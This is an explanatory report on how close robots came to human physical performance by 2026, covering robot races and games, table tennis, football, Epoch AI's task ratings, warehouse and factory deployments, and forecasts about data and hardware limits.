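An autonomous Lightning won, although a remote-controlled Lightning ran the fastest time, 48:19. The organisers ranked both classes together but multiplied remote-controlled times by 1.2, which raised 48:19 to about 57:59. Autonomous Lightnings therefore took the first three places. A remote-controlled robot would have had to finish in about 42 minutes to win.

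Robots started 30 seconds apart and wore timing chips. A judge in a golf cart accompanied each robot and recorded rule violations, battery changes and penalties, according to the Beijing Municipal Government's *Who is Winner?* (2026). Barriers or planted strips separated the robots from the human runners.

The autonomous robots had help too. Before the race, the Beijing Municipal Government (2025) promised every team help with mapping the course. More than 70 teams rehearsed the whole event a week beforehand, and support crews followed the robots on race day. According to a Chinese press report (Li, 2026), the rules let people intervene in an autonomous robot's run in only four situations.

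Of the 102 teams, 47 finished, 18 with autonomous robots and 29 with remote-controlled ones, according to Bonifield (2026), in *Humanoid 'Lightning' robot smashes the half-marathon record*. The organisers said 38% of entries were autonomous, or about 39 teams, so roughly 46% of the teams in each class finished. Autonomy therefore doesn't seem to have made robots more likely to drop out, although stronger teams may have been more willing to attempt it.

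Reports disagree about whether the champion fell. One Lightning hit a barrier near the finish, and staff had to set it back on its feet. Smithsonian magazine's *A Humanoid Robot Just Beat the Human World Record* (2026) identifies it as the winner, but Gizmodo's *This Goofy Humanoid Robot Can Run a Half Marathon Faster Than You* says it was the remote-controlled robot that ran 48:19. If Gizmodo is right, the autonomous champion may have run the whole course without being picked up.

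### What the race changed

Lightning's half-marathon result overturns the earlier finding that two-legged robots run more slowly than people on roads, and it weakens the claim that animals outrun robots. Overheating no longer prevents a robot from running fast for 50 minutes. An Honor engineer told Liu and Hu (2026) that Lightning's pump moves more than four litres of coolant a minute (*Honor's Robot Smashes Human Record at World's Second Half-Marathon for Androids*).

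The race is weaker evidence about battery life. One charge could in principle hold enough energy for the distance, but it is unclear whether the winner changed batteries. Xinhua's photographs show engineers changing batteries in several other robots. Even without a change, running for 50 minutes would not show that a robot can work an eight-hour shift.

Rough ground is also still a problem. The course was harder than the previous year's, with slopes, sharp bends, manhole covers and changes between hard and soft surfaces, but the teams knew where these were. The organisers put rubble and other emergency obstacles in a separate contest with 17 challenges, described in the Beijing Municipal Government's *Marathon Ahead* (2026).

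Rodney Brooks, a co-founder of the robot-vacuum company iRobot, called the race "just a stupid publicity stunt" in Scientific American's *A robot ran a half marathon faster than a human* (2026). He objected that the robots ran a premapped course with support crews and showed no ability to run safely among people. This is somewhat unfair, because elite human runners also follow a marked course and take drinks from helpers. His better point is that an observer can't infer as much from Lightning's run as from a person's. Someone who runs a fast half-marathon can almost certainly also cross a crowded street or run in an unfamiliar town.

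Alan Fern, who trains walking robots at Oregon State University, accepted that the robots were autonomous for this task, much as a car can be autonomous at keeping to its lane. He suggested that a more interesting test would be to put a robot in a crowded market it has never seen and have it get through without hitting anyone.

Lightning's body would be little use for most other jobs. Yanran Ding, a roboticist at the University of Michigan, pointed out its huge hip and knee motors, light shins and feet, and arms just large enough for balance. Light feet reduce the energy a runner loses each time a foot hits the ground. Ding concluded that hardware is no longer the limit and that engineers can now concentrate on algorithms. That may be true of running on roads, but Lightning's arms are made only for balance, so its running isn't evidence that hardware is good enough for tasks like folding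 laundry.

### The World Humanoid Robot Games

Beijing has also held two World Humanoid Robot Games, in August 2025 and August 2026. The first drew 280 teams, and the second drew 666 teams with more than 2,000 robots. The robots competed against one another, so comparisons with people rely on human records set elsewhere.

| Event | Winner or best robot, 2025 | Best robot, 2026 | Men's world record |
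|---|---|---|---|
| 100 m | 21.50 s | 8.64 s | 9.58 s |
| 1,500 m | 6:34.40 | 2:21.64 | 3:26.00 |
| High jump | 0.96 m, standing | 2.88 m, standing | 2.45 m, with a run-up |

The 2026 running times are for the larger class of robots. In the smaller class, the winners ran the 100 m in 11.98 seconds and the 400 m in 45.66 seconds, both slower than the human records, according to the Beijing Municipal Government's *2nd World Humanoid Robot Games Conclude* (2026).

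The large robots' best time was 10% shorter than the human record over 100 m and 31% shorter over 1,500 m. Between those distances, people slow from an average of 10.4 m/s to 7.3 m/s because muscles can't sustain a sprint, while the robots slowed only from 11.6 m/s to 10.6 m/s. Over the half-marathon in April, the robot's time was 12% shorter than Kiplimo's. That robot was a different model, and it raced four months earlier, but heat and battery capacity also matter more over 50 minutes than over two minutes.

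Comparing the robot's standing high jump with the human record set with a run-up favours the human, because people jump higher with a run-up than from a standstill. Live Science's *Faster than Usain Bolt?* (2026) rightly treats the standing jump as a different event, but that doesn't make the robot's jump less remarkable.

The robots could not stop. Several sprinters, including the champion, crashed into a padded barrier after the finish. The Associated Press' *A robot sprinter shatters a 100-meter record again as sparks fly* (2026) reported that sparks flew from some, staff used fire extinguishers, and nearly all the runners left on stretchers. Race times don't reflect any of this, but a warehouse robot that can't stop at the end of an aisle is useless, however fast it is.

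Scott Walter, a robotics analyst at the investment fund RoboStrategy, told Live Science that the teams had simplified the sprinting robots' shoulders, elbows, hips and ankles, and left off the wrists and hands. This made the robots lighter and gave them fewer parts to coordinate, but left them without hands to pass a relay baton.

The Games also included 21 events based on practical work, where the standard was far lower. In one, a robot had 30 minutes to connect charging cables to three cars and then put the cables back. Most drivers do this in a minute or two per car, not counting charging time. The organisers probably didn't expect robots to match human speed, since they allowed so much time, but the limit doesn't show how fast the best robot was.

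### Table tennis against ranked players

Sony's table-tennis robot, Ace, has played people under nearly the same rules as a human match. In April 2025 it played five elite players, who each had more than ten years' experience and trained about 20 hours a week, and two professionals from the Japanese league. According to Science Japan, it won three of its five matches against the elite players and lost both against the professionals. SlashGear's *Sony's AI Robot Took On Human Table Tennis Pros* reported that Ace won seven of 13 games against the elite players and one of seven against the professionals.

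Ace then improved quickly. It first beat a professional in December 2025. Sony AI's *What Happened After the Nature Paper* (2026) reports wins over seven ranked professionals between February and April 2026, including Miyuu Kihara, the world number 26. *Hardware Design for Table Tennis Robot Capable of Beating Professional Players* (Mukai, Adodin and Torrente, 2026) counts eight wins against nine professionals that spring, including one over Miu Hirano, a two-time Olympic silver medallist once ranked fifth in the world. Both counts come from Sony's own researchers, and they may differ because only the first is limited to ranked players.

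The matches followed International Table Tennis Federation rules, with a few changes for safety. For example, players could not enter the opponent's side of the court and did not change ends. These changes probably made little difference to the scores. The robot's body matters much more. Ace is an arm with six joints on a platform that slides in two directions, so it doesn't need to balance or walk. Mukai and colleagues designed it specially because they knew of no commercial industrial robot with enough speed, acceleration and reach to play professionals.

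Ace also sees the table differently from its opponent, using nine high-speed cameras and three units with event cameras, according to Particle's *Sony AI's Ace Robot Defeats Elite Table Tennis Players in Regulated Matches*. All of that would be hard to fit into a humanoid's head, so the match is a poor test of whether a humanoid can win at table tennis, though it is a fair test of whether a machine can.

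A humanoid robot has also played table tennis, with more modest results. *HITTER* (2025) describes a humanoid that returned 24 of 26 balls (92.3%) thrown to it across a wide area. Its longest rally with a person lasted 106 shots. If the robot hit half of those, its chance of making 53 returns in a row at the same 92.3% rate would be only about 1.4%. The balls in the rally were therefore probably easier than the test balls, as one would expect if the human partner was trying to keep the rally going. An opponent trying to win would hit balls that were difficult to return.

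### Football and the 2050 goal

RoboCup is an international robotics competition that began in 1997. *Sim2Real Reinforcement Learning for Soccer skills* (2025) recounts that its founders wanted a team of autonomous humanoids to beat the 2050 World Cup champions. Football is a harder test of a single body than sprinting because a player has to run, stop, turn, kick, follow the ball and cooperate with teammates, without knowing where the opponents will be. Against people, a robot would also have to tackle without injuring anyone.

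So far, RoboCup's main matches have been between robots. ARTEMIS, the robot described in *A Hierarchical, Model-Based System for High-Performance Humanoid Soccer* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), won the adult-size competition in 2024. Its designers gave it a special foot so that it could kick hard without breaking its stride. In 2026, RoboCup hosted what *B-Human '26* (2026) calls the first humanoid matches with eleven players on each side.

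B-Human, the German team behind that paper, won all its three-a-side and five-a-side games in its division after less than six months with a new type of robot. Its most important remaining task is to get the robots to track and play balls in the air. A human team could exploit that weakness just by chipping the ball over the robots' heads. The 2050 target is 24 years away, and wins over other robots don't show whether the teams are on course to meet it. Regular matches against human amateurs, starting with children's teams, would be a better test.

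### What a win at one task proves

A win proves that somebody can build a machine to do that task under those conditions. It can also show how fast teams progress once they have a fixed target. The winning half-marathon time fell by 69% in a year and the 100 m time by 60%. Honor engineer Du Xiaodi told Yang and Li (2026), in *Robots outrun humans at Beijing half marathon*, that the company moved from phones to humanoids "in just one year". Fern saw no scientific advance behind the faster robots and credited engineering and investment. That is encouraging for other well-defined tasks, because it suggests that money and effort can sometimes be enough.

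But running is unusually well suited to this approach. A stopwatch gives an exact score, and engineers can train a robot to run in simulation before it touches a road. Cloth is harder to simulate than a hard surface, and a neatly folded shirt is harder to score than a race. Rehearsing a week ahead also helps less in a home, where things get moved around.

The record also comes from the best of many attempts. An employer would care more about how the typical robot performs, and more than half the teams in the 2026 half-marathon did not finish. Professional table tennis is better evidence of typical performance, since Ace had to win repeatedly against different opponents.

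One design can sometimes win several contests. *Chinese robot beats Usain Bolt's 100m world record* (Majumdar, 2026) reports that a Lightning also ran a practice 100 m in 9.32 seconds. No person has held the world record at both 100 m and the half-marathon, so the robot may be a more versatile runner than any human. But the two distances need much the same movement. Lightning could not take the place of Ace, which competes at a table and cannot run.

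Wins by separate machines can all count towards high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), but there are a great many tasks. If there were 1,000 distinct physical tasks and each took one team a year, a hundred teams would need ten years, even if every attempt succeeded. Shared parts such as Honor's cooling system would shorten that, and a general robot that could learn new tasks without a new body would shorten it far more.

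Walter expects somebody to attempt the decathlon record next. The decathlon includes the pole vault, shot put, discus and javelin, so a team that wanted to win it with one robot would have to put its hands back on.

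## Robots under test and in paid work

Tests that count failures as well as successes, and records of robots working for paying customers, show how robots perform day to day, including when something goes wrong, such as a box splitting open. Much of this evidence comes from the companies that make the robots.

### Fourteen tasks

Epoch AI reviewed this evidence for 14 tasks in February 2026. It counted only robots that perceive their surroundings and act without human control. This excludes most industrial robots, such as an arm that follows a script to weld the same joint on thousands of cars. For each task, Epoch AI judged the robot that did best, whether or not it looked like a person.

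It used four measures. Reliability covers how often a robot succeeds and how it fails. Speed is relative to a person's. Cost includes providing any special conditions the robot needs, such as an area without people. Transfer is the ability to do the task with new objects or in a new place with little retraining.

Epoch AI then placed each task at one of five stages. In *early research*, robots have shown only fragments of the task. At *significant limits in lab*, they have shown separate skills under severe constraints. At *validated in lab*, they can do most of the task fairly reliably in controlled conditions. In *pilot deployment*, they are in real use within a small area or a narrow role. In *production deployment*, they do the work commercially and have proven worth the money.

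| Task | Stage, February 2026 | Main limit at the time |
|---|---|---|
| Cook simple meals | Early research | No complete recipe for pasta or salad |
| Assemble IKEA furniture | Early research | A robot placed planks, but a person drove the screws |
| Connect cables inside a PC | Significant limits in lab | No robot had tried it inside a cramped case |
| Insert small objects | Significant limits in lab | Slow, and no success shown with new objects |
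| Clean a kitchen | Significant limits in lab | No robot did the dishes, the storing and the surfaces |
| Take out the trash | Significant limits in lab | No robot took the bag out of its bin or closed it |
| Water plants | Significant limits in lab | Water on the leaves and the floor |
| Sort parcels | Validated in lab | About four times slower than a worker |
| Fold laundry | Validated in lab | 95% success on T-shirts, 75% on jeans |
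| Tidy a bedroom | Validated in lab | Frequent failures on the first try |
| Deliver food | Pilot deployment | Small zones in a few cities |
| Take a person through a building | Pilot deployment | No single robot did the whole journey |
| Pick mixed items in a warehouse | Production deployment | Robots that barely move from their spot |
| Inspect things underwater | Production deployment | About two hours of battery life |

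Robots do best where small mistakes are harmless or where people can arrange the surroundings to suit them. A delivery robot can be a few inches off course and still reach the door, but a gripper that far off misses the cup. Driverless taxis, which Epoch AI did not rate as a separate task, are the largest success in navigation. Waymo reached about 450,000 trips a week in five American cities in 2025, according to the *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly survey by Stanford's institute for human-centred AI. Remote staff can still take over when a car needs help.

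The clearest change since February has been in parcel sorting, where humanoids from the American company Figure had almost matched a person's speed by May. Figure also released a video on 8 May in which two robots tidied a bedroom and made the bed in under two minutes, according to the Bulgarian news report *Хуманоидни роботи вече са на пълно работно време в склад* (Money.bg). One video doesn't show how often the robots succeed or whether they could tidy another bedroom, so the rating should stay the same.

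Generalist's claim of production-level success rates on many manual skills might raise the rating for small objects if someone outside the company confirms it. The charging-cable event at the World Humanoid Robot Games is weak evidence of how well robots can handle PC cables, because a car's charging port is large and easy to reach. No public result since February appears to justify changing the other ratings.

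### Keys, laces and slow hands

Robots have inserted several kinds of small objects, a task that takes precision. A robot from Physical Intelligence, an American company, unlocked a door and a lockbox with a key, about five times slower than a person. It turned the key to the right angle without looking at the keyhole, so it had probably learned those particular locks. The demonstration was part of the Robot Olympics, a set of everyday challenges on which the company's robots succeeded about 52% of the time on average.

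A 52% success rate is too low for an everyday task like unlocking a door. But the company reported collecting less than nine hours of training data for most of these tasks, so the method may be able to do much better.

Shoelaces are harder to handle than stiff parts because they bend. ByteDance's robot threaded them through eyelets with 83% success. Google DeepMind's robot, trained on 2,000 demonstrations, laced a shoe 70% of the time when the laces started in an easy position. When the laces started in a messy position, success fell to 40%, even with 3,000 demonstrations. One research robot inserted four kinds of stiff plug with 100% success, but took 27 seconds for each.

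Epoch AI found that robots are typically three to ten times slower than people. It argued that speed isn't the main obstacle, partly because a robot can work 20 hours a day. A longer day makes up for only some of the difference, however. Against a person who works eight hours, the robot breaks even if it is

20 / 8 = 2.5 times slower.

A robot that works three times slower than a person does 6.7 hours of human work in a day, and one that works ten times slower does two. A slow robot may still be worth buying if it is cheap enough. The case for buying one is stronger in homes, where a robot that takes all morning to do the laundry still saves its owner from doing it.

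### Where the 88% figure comes from

*Humanoid Robot Hype Meets an 88% Household Task Fail Rate* (Ticong, April 2026) reported that humanoids still fail at roughly 88% of household tasks. The figure comes from the *AI Index Report*, which lists a 12% success rate for robots on "real household tasks" in its opening highlights.

The 2025 BEHAVIOR Challenge tested robots on household chores in simulated homes. The competition was based on BEHAVIOR-1K, a benchmark of 1,000 activities chosen by asking people which chores they would like robots to do. The winning team, Robot Learning Collective, completed 12.4% of the tasks in full. With partial credit for unfinished tasks, it scored 26%.

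Stanford HAI contrasts this result with an 89.4% success rate on RLBench and presents the difference as a gap between predictable laboratories and unpredictable homes, but both benchmarks are simulations. RLBench's 18 tasks are short, such as stacking a few items, and the robot gets 100 demonstrations of each. The BEHAVIOR tasks are long and require the robot to move around. Length alone could explain the difference, since a robot that succeeds at each step 89.4% of the time would complete an 18-step task only about 13% of the time.

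Real homes might produce a higher or lower score. A simulation has no worn gears or greasy camera lenses, but it may also model contact badly, so that a grasp that would work in a real kitchen fails. The figure describes the best program in one year's competition, not the failure rate of any humanoid on sale or of humanoids in general. Epoch AI's ratings are better evidence that robots can't yet do most housework, because the ratings are based largely on real machines.

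A robot can also finish a task in a dangerous way. ResponsibleRobotBench, another test in the index, has 23 tasks with hazards such as fire, electricity and people nearby, and counts a task as a success only if the robot also completed it safely. GPT-4o scored highest of the five AI models tested, at 0.64. It is now an old model, so the result mainly shows that ordinary success rates can leave out safety.

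### Language models at the controls

Models such as Claude learn mostly from text and images, and they improve quickly. If they could also control robots without special training, progress in software might carry over to physical work almost at once. In *Claude plays robotics*, a study from the AI company Anthropic, Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026) tested whether twelve models from five companies could do this.

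In simulation, the models controlled simple devices such as a balancing pendulum, as well as a Unitree Go2 quadruped, a G1 humanoid and an arm in a kitchen. A model could directly choose each movement or motor force, write a program to control the robot, or train a controller by trial and error. In the easiest arrangement, it gave instructions to a controller that others had already trained. Most models had 35 attempts at each of the simpler tests and 200 at a set of 40 kitchen tasks.

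Claude Opus 4 had the lowest overall score, 0.115, and Claude Mythos Preview the highest, 0.389. The overall score is an average across bodies and tasks, adjusted to a common scale, and excludes the navigation tests with a trained walking controller. It combines very different results. Several models wrote programs that kept the quadruped balanced for nearly two seconds, but no model ever got the humanoid to stand up from the floor.

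When they controlled the arm directly, the models completed between 0% and 5.5% of the kitchen tasks, such as putting a plate on the stove. Newer models more often reached and touched the right object before failing. On a ten-task subset, Mythos Preview's success rate rose from 6% to 32% when it could move a small marker over the camera image and query what was there and how far away it was. Other aids, such as colour-coded depth maps, hardly helped with the arm. The models seem to have trouble working out exactly where objects are, even when they recognise them.

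Berman and colleagues made the legged-robot tests easier by pausing the simulation while the model decided what to do. Real-time control would need about 83 decisions a second, but the models made one every 2.5 to 5 seconds, so they would have to be at least 200 times faster. The arm doesn't fall over while it waits for a decision, so its results depend much less on speed.

A few informal trials used a real Go2. In one, the robot walked into a rubbish bin, caught a leg on it and dragged it for a couple of metres, because the model had wrongly classed the bin as safely to one side. In another, Grok 4.1 Fast detected the target table's reflection in a glass door and sent the robot charging at the door until somebody stopped it. No model could steer the robot around one loop of the office corridors by sight.

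The language models did far better when they could instruct a trained controller. The arm's controller was MolmoAct, a model that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. MolmoAct proposed each movement, and the language model could accept, change or replace it. Every language model's success rate rose well above its rate under direct control, but none did as well as MolmoAct alone on the 40 familiar tasks, because they changed or replaced movements that were already correct.

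General-purpose models will therefore not replace specialised robot software soon, though they may become useful for supervising it. Anthropic designed the tests and made six of the twelve models, so it had an interest in the results. However, the study reports failures openly, and its low scores are unlikely to help sell the models.

### New objects and new places

Epoch AI considers transfer to new objects and rooms the main obstacle to turning demonstrations into useful work. It rarely found evidence that a robot could do a task with objects or in rooms it hadn't trained on, except for laundry and tidying. Physical Intelligence trained one model on data from about 104 homes. In homes it had never seen, the model did almost as well as a version trained in those homes. A later model folded 50 new items in a new home.

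A new room may be an easier test than a familiar room under new conditions. A household robot would encounter dried-on food and a nearly full dishwasher every week, but nobody had tested whether the company's robots could cope with either.

A model can fail at new tasks even in familiar settings. Berman and colleagues created three new tasks in kitchen scenes from MolmoAct's standard benchmark, and MolmoAct completed none of them on its own. Language models supervising it sometimes succeeded, and Mythos Preview completed a considerable share. The exact rates are uncertain because each model had only 36 attempts, but a supervisor that hinders familiar work may help with unfamiliar work.

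Broad training seems to be the right direction. The Toyota Research Institute compared a pretrained model, adapted to various tasks, with specialist models trained on one task each. Across 1,800 real attempts and 47,000 simulated ones, the pretrained model did at least as well on nearly every task.

Poor transfer matters less in a warehouse, where the owner can keep the shelves, lighting and containers the same, than on a construction site, which changes every day.

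### Arms in warehouses

Amazon's Vulcan robot is a fixed arm that picks items from storage pods and puts others away. It can handle a book and then a bag of sweets without crushing the sweets. Epoch AI reports that it is close to human speed on each operation and calls a person when it can't handle an item. It works in an area without people and can move only a little in any direction. Amazon still described it as a beta version in 2025.

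Boston Dynamics' Stretch unloads heavy boxes from containers for customers including the clothing company Gap, and apparently does so faster than a person. Epoch AI estimates its price at $300,000 to $500,000. An employee has to bring it to each container, so it is autonomous only while it unloads.

Roboticists told Epoch AI that such warehouse robots succeed more than 99% of the time, and possibly 99.9%. The difference sounds trivial, but it decides how many people a warehouse still needs. If a robot makes 600 picks an hour and succeeds with probability p, the number of failures an hour is

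600 × (1 − p).

A robot that makes 600 attempts an hour fails six times an hour at a 99% success rate and once every 100 minutes at 99.9%. If a person takes two minutes to walk over and sort out each failure, the robot needs 12 minutes of help an hour at 99% and 1.2 minutes at 99.9%.

| Success rate | Failures an hour | Human help an hour | Robots one person could look after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 30 | 60 minutes | 1 |
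| 99% | 6 | 12 minutes | 5 |
| 99.9% | 0.6 | 1.2 minutes | 50 |

A picking robot that is right 95% of the time needs a full-time attendant, who could do the picking instead. At 99%, one attendant can look after five robots, and at 99.9%, fifty. In practice the number would be lower, because two robots sometimes fail at once and one has to wait. Greater reliability hardly matters after that, because going from 99.9% to 99.99% saves only about another minute of the attendant's time per robot each hour.

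The consequences of each failure matter as much as the number of failures. If a robot puts a parcel down with its barcode hidden, a scanner can reject the parcel and send it round again. A broken bottle of cooking oil could stop the whole line. Failures are a bigger problem in homes because there is no attendant. A robot that succeeds 95% of the time will fold one T-shirt badly in a basket of 20, on average, which is tolerable, but nobody would accept one broken glass in every 20.

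### Humanoids and other newcomers

Agility Robotics' Digit has moved more than 100,000 plastic containers, called totes, for the logistics company GXO under a paid contract, according to New Market Pitch's *Humanoid Robotics Leaderboard Tracker (2026)* (2026). This is a weak source because the publisher sells market research. The total is also hard to interpret without the hours worked, since moving 100,000 totes would take nearly 1,700 hours at one a minute but fewer than 560 at three a minute.

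The record from BMW's car plant in South Carolina includes hours. Figure's older humanoid, Figure 02, spent 11 months there and loaded more than 90,000 parts for over 30,000 vehicles in more than 1,250 hours of running time, as Stanford HAI reports. That works out at

90,000 / 1,250 = 72 parts an hour,

or one every 50 seconds. Spread over 11 months of weekdays, 1,250 hours is a little more than five hours a day. The robot may have been waiting for the production line much of the time, so 50 seconds doesn't have to be its top speed. Without a figure for a person at the same station, or for how often staff stepped in, it is impossible to say whether the robot saved BMW any labour.

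At CATL, a Chinese battery maker, humanoids plug connectors into battery packs. The company claims they work at human speed with 99% reliability. That would be impressive because the connectors hang from flexible cables, which twist and sag. If the claim is accurate, robots can already do one kind of cable work in a factory, though they have not attempted it inside a PC.

DYNA Robotics has some of the most detailed figures, which cover its laundry-folding robots. Its robot folded more than 200,000 towels in three months for ten commercial clients, and 99% passed a quality check. In an earlier test, it folded over 850 napkins in 24 hours without human help, at a 99.4% success rate and about 60% of human speed. That is one napkin every 102 seconds, which implies that a person would need about a minute for each. A minute is long for a simple fold, so either the fold was elaborate or the 60%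 left out pauses between napkins.

| Robot and work | Hours | Against a human worker | Human help | Source of the figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vulcan, picking and storing | Not given | Close to human speed | When it can't handle an item | Epoch AI |
| Stretch, unloading boxes | Not given | Appears faster | Someone brings it to each container | Epoch AI |
| Digit, moving totes | Not given | Not given | Not given | New Market Pitch |
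| Figure 02, loading car parts | Over 1,250 | Not given | Not given | Stanford HAI |
| CATL's humanoids, plugging in connectors | Not given | Human speed, as claimed | Not given | CATL, through Epoch AI |

Companies that publish how many parts a robot moved could also publish how often somebody had to help it, but few do, which leaves gaps in the table. Loki Robotics, which runs cleaning robots in offices and on campuses, is a partial exception. It says that its robots have worked eight-hour shifts for more than six months and that many unusual situations required teleoperation.

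### Two hundred hours of parcels

In May 2026, RoboStrategy analyst Scott Walter said humanoids would be of limited use until they could work a full eight-hour shift at human pace. Brett Adcock, Figure's chief executive, replied that his robots did so every day, and he livestreamed them the next day. The robots picked up parcels, turned them barcode down and placed them on a conveyor belt. They also pressed plastic packaging flat so that a scanner could read it, according to Asia Business Daily's *Will Parcel Sorting Part-Time Jobs Disappear?*

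Figure let the stream run on, and it ended after 200 hours and nearly 250,000 packages without a hardware failure, according to an Interesting Engineering report quoted by Human Progress. That is an average of 2.9 seconds per package. In February, Epoch AI had rated Figure's parcel sorting as roughly four times slower than an average worker's, based on a one-hour video.

Three robots, which viewers named Bob, Frank and Gary, took turns at the belt. According to Fox News' *Humanoid robots work nonstop package test*, Figure said that nobody controlled the robots remotely, that they reset themselves after problems, and that when one needed maintenance, it left and another replaced it. So no single robot worked the full 200 hours. eWeek's *Figure AI’s Robots Work 17-Hour Shift, Sort 22,000 Packages* noted, while the run was still under way, that nobody outside the company had audited it. Some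 viewers doubted that the robots were autonomous, according to TechRadar's *Figure AI streamed humanoid robots sorting packages for 8 hours straight*.

Figure also held a ten-hour contest between its robots and an intern named Aime. The intern sorted 12,924 packages and the robots 12,732, a difference of 1.5%. Heise online's *Figure AI demonstrates robot in 200-hour work deployment* quoted Adcock as saying, "This is the last time a human will ever win." ProPakistani's *Human Intern Beats Humanoid Robot at Its Own Game* (2026) reported that the robots had taken the lead around the fifth hour, after Aime went to the toilet.

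Press reports give the speed of Aime, the intern, as 2.79 seconds per package, but that is ten hours divided by 12,924 packages, so it includes breaks. ForkLog's *Figure AI’s Robots Defeated by Human in Parcel Sorting Contest* (2026) reports that the law entitled Aime to breaks and lunch, while the robots replaced one another and kept going. If the breaks came to an hour, Aime took about 2.5 seconds per package while working, which is clearly faster than the robots' 2.83. Over a whole day the robots would easily have won, because they could have kept sorting after Aime's shift ended.

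Each robot did roughly the work of one person on a normal shift. A person working eight hours a day at Aime's average pace would sort about 86,000 packages over the 200 hours. The team of at least three robots sorted nearly three times as many. Epoch AI gives the price of this model as $130,000.

Sorting also has to be accurate. Figure's count apparently included packages with the barcode facing the wrong way. Roboticist Ayanna Howard saw several of these during the stream, and saw a robot knock a package off the belt, according to Humanoid Guide's *Figure AI humanoids demonstrate 24-hour sorting in livestream*. She also pointed out that a real sorting centre involves much more than this one step. At 1,250 packages an hour, 99% accuracy would mean 12 or 13 mistakes an hour, and 95% would mean more than 60. A viewer could count the actual mistakes from the recording, but it would take a long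 time.

The conveyor was a loop, so the same packages kept coming back. If it held 200, each went past about 1,250 times. The stream is good evidence that the robots can repeat a fast movement for days, which would have been hard to believe a year earlier. But a real warehouse has more varied parcels, such as wet bags or rolled-up carpets, and the stream is poor evidence that the robots could sort those. Parcel sorting should stay at "validated in lab" until a customer's robots do it.

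### How much a success proves

A company can film a robot forty times and publish only the best attempt. Even if the robot succeeds just 5.5% of the time, as the best language model did in Anthropic's kitchen, the company has a 90% chance of filming at least one success. An edited video therefore proves that a robot can do the task, which is worth knowing if nobody thought it possible, but it is nearly useless as evidence of reliability. Speeding up the video also hides how slow the robot is.

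An uncut recording is better than an edited one because it includes the failures. If a robot succeeds about 300 times in a row, it is reasonable to conclude, with 95% confidence, that it succeeds at least 99% of the time. Showing 99.9% takes about 3,000 successes in a row, which a warehouse robot could achieve in five hours. But these figures apply only to the conditions in the recording. Three thousand picks of the same box are little evidence of how the robot will handle a different one, so a fair test of transfer needs many different objects, chosen by someone other than the robot's maker.

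Benchmarks make comparison fairer by putting different robots or programs through the same tasks. They are expensive to run on real machines because somebody has to put everything back after each attempt, as It Can Think's *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?* explains, so many use simulation. RoboArena uses real robots and keeps costs down by holding a sort of tournament, in which volunteers compare two programs at a time to produce a ranking like the one in chess. The ranking is relative, so the top program can still fail most of the time if its rivals fail more often. It can also be gamed, and some teams that volunteered to judge programs often failed to finish the comparisons they had taken on.

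Paid work exposes robots to conditions that no benchmark includes, such as dust, shift changes and pressure to keep the line moving. It can still mislead, because the maker chooses a suitable task, the customer may be paying a promotional price, and pilots that go badly tend to go unannounced. Shimel (2026), in *Bodies, Brains and the Real World*, proposes judging robots by whether customers pay repeatedly for useful work without "a human quietly standing behind the curtain". A second order is better evidence than a first, because by then the customer has seen the failures that the maker didn't publish. It is better still if the price covers the wages of any staff the maker keeps on site to help the robots.

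## Arguments over how fast robots will catch up

Roboticists who watch the same demonstration can make forecasts that differ by decades. Those who expect a long delay cite touch, training data and the slow work of building hardware as obstacles. Others expect robots to improve about as quickly as language models did, and some think robots will then build more robots and transform the economy. The two sides agree more than they seem to, and most of their disagreement comes from a few unsettled premises.

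### Moravec's paradox

In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that computers could match adults at checkers and intelligence tests but could hardly see or move as well as a one-year-old. This contrast became known as *Moravec's paradox*. He attributed it to evolution, which has been refining animals' senses and movements for a billion years, whereas abstract thought is perhaps less than 100,000 years old. If skills that took longer to evolve are harder to engineer, machines should master physical work well after desk work.

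*Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, an essay that quotes both passages, replies that nobody has tested the pattern. Thousands of tasks are easy for both people and machines, such as judging how bright an image is, and many others are hard for both, such as predicting hit songs. Researchers seldom discuss either kind. In a hypothetical set of 400 tasks, with 100 for each combination of easy or hard for people and easy or hard for machines, a task's difficulty for people would not predict its difficulty for machines. But if researchers discussed 90 tasks from each group that fits the paradox and 10 from each group that doesn't, nine in ten of the tasks they discussed would seem to confirm it.

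The essay also points out that people once cited computer vision as an example of the paradox, until machines became much better at recognising objects around 2012. The main ideas behind that breakthrough predated Moravec's book. A similar advance in robotics could come just as suddenly, so the paradox is weak evidence that physical jobs are safe for decades.

Within robotics too, the evolutionary age of a skill is a poor guide to how hard it is to engineer. Robots can already outrun the best people on a road, but they still can't fold shirts as well and as fast as a shop assistant. Moravec's reasoning implies that legs should be harder to engineer than skilled hands, because animals have walked on legs for hundreds of millions of years, while our ancestors have made stone tools for only about three million.

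These objections do not rule out the weaker claim in Erdil (2024), *Moravec’s paradox and its implications*, that a task's difficulty for people is at best weakly related to its difficulty for machines. Computers could multiply ten-digit numbers in the 1950s but could not outline every cat in a photograph as well as a person until the 2010s. A task that a child can do may therefore still be far from solved for machines, though this gives no reason to expect machines to master physical work last.

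Physical Intelligence's *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025) offers a different explanation: robots lag because they lack data. Machines can learn many skills that engineers can't program, but only from examples. The internet has few examples of physical skills such as moving an arm to scrub a greasy pan, because nobody writes down how to do it. If this is right, the delay depends on how fast companies can collect the data.

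### The shortage of robot data

The best-known estimate of the shortage of robot training data comes from *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year “Data Gap”* (Goldberg, 2025). Ken Goldberg is a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-founded Ambi Robotics, which makes parcel-sorting machines. He estimates that a person would need about 100,000 years to read and view the text and images used to train a large vision-language model. The largest set of robot data he knew of contained about one year of recordings.

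His first figure is easy to check roughly. Stanford University's *The Stanford Emerging Technology Review 2026* (2026) says that Meta trained a Llama model on 15 trillion tokens, the pieces of words that language models process. If a token is three quarters of a word and a person reads 240 words a minute without sleeping, that takes

(15 × 10¹² × 0.75) / (240 × 60 × 24 × 365) ≈ 89,000 years.

The robot figure is plausible too. According to the same review, the largest robot datasets contain about a million *episodes*, each a recording of one attempt at a task. If each episode lasts half a minute, a million of them add up to just under a year of recordings.

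Goldberg concludes that at current rates of data collection, a general-purpose robot would take 100,000 years to arrive. He doesn't mean this as a forecast, since companies can collect data faster by using more robots. Ten thousand robots recording day and night could collect enough in ten years. He expects learning from data to produce general-purpose robots eventually, but questions how soon.

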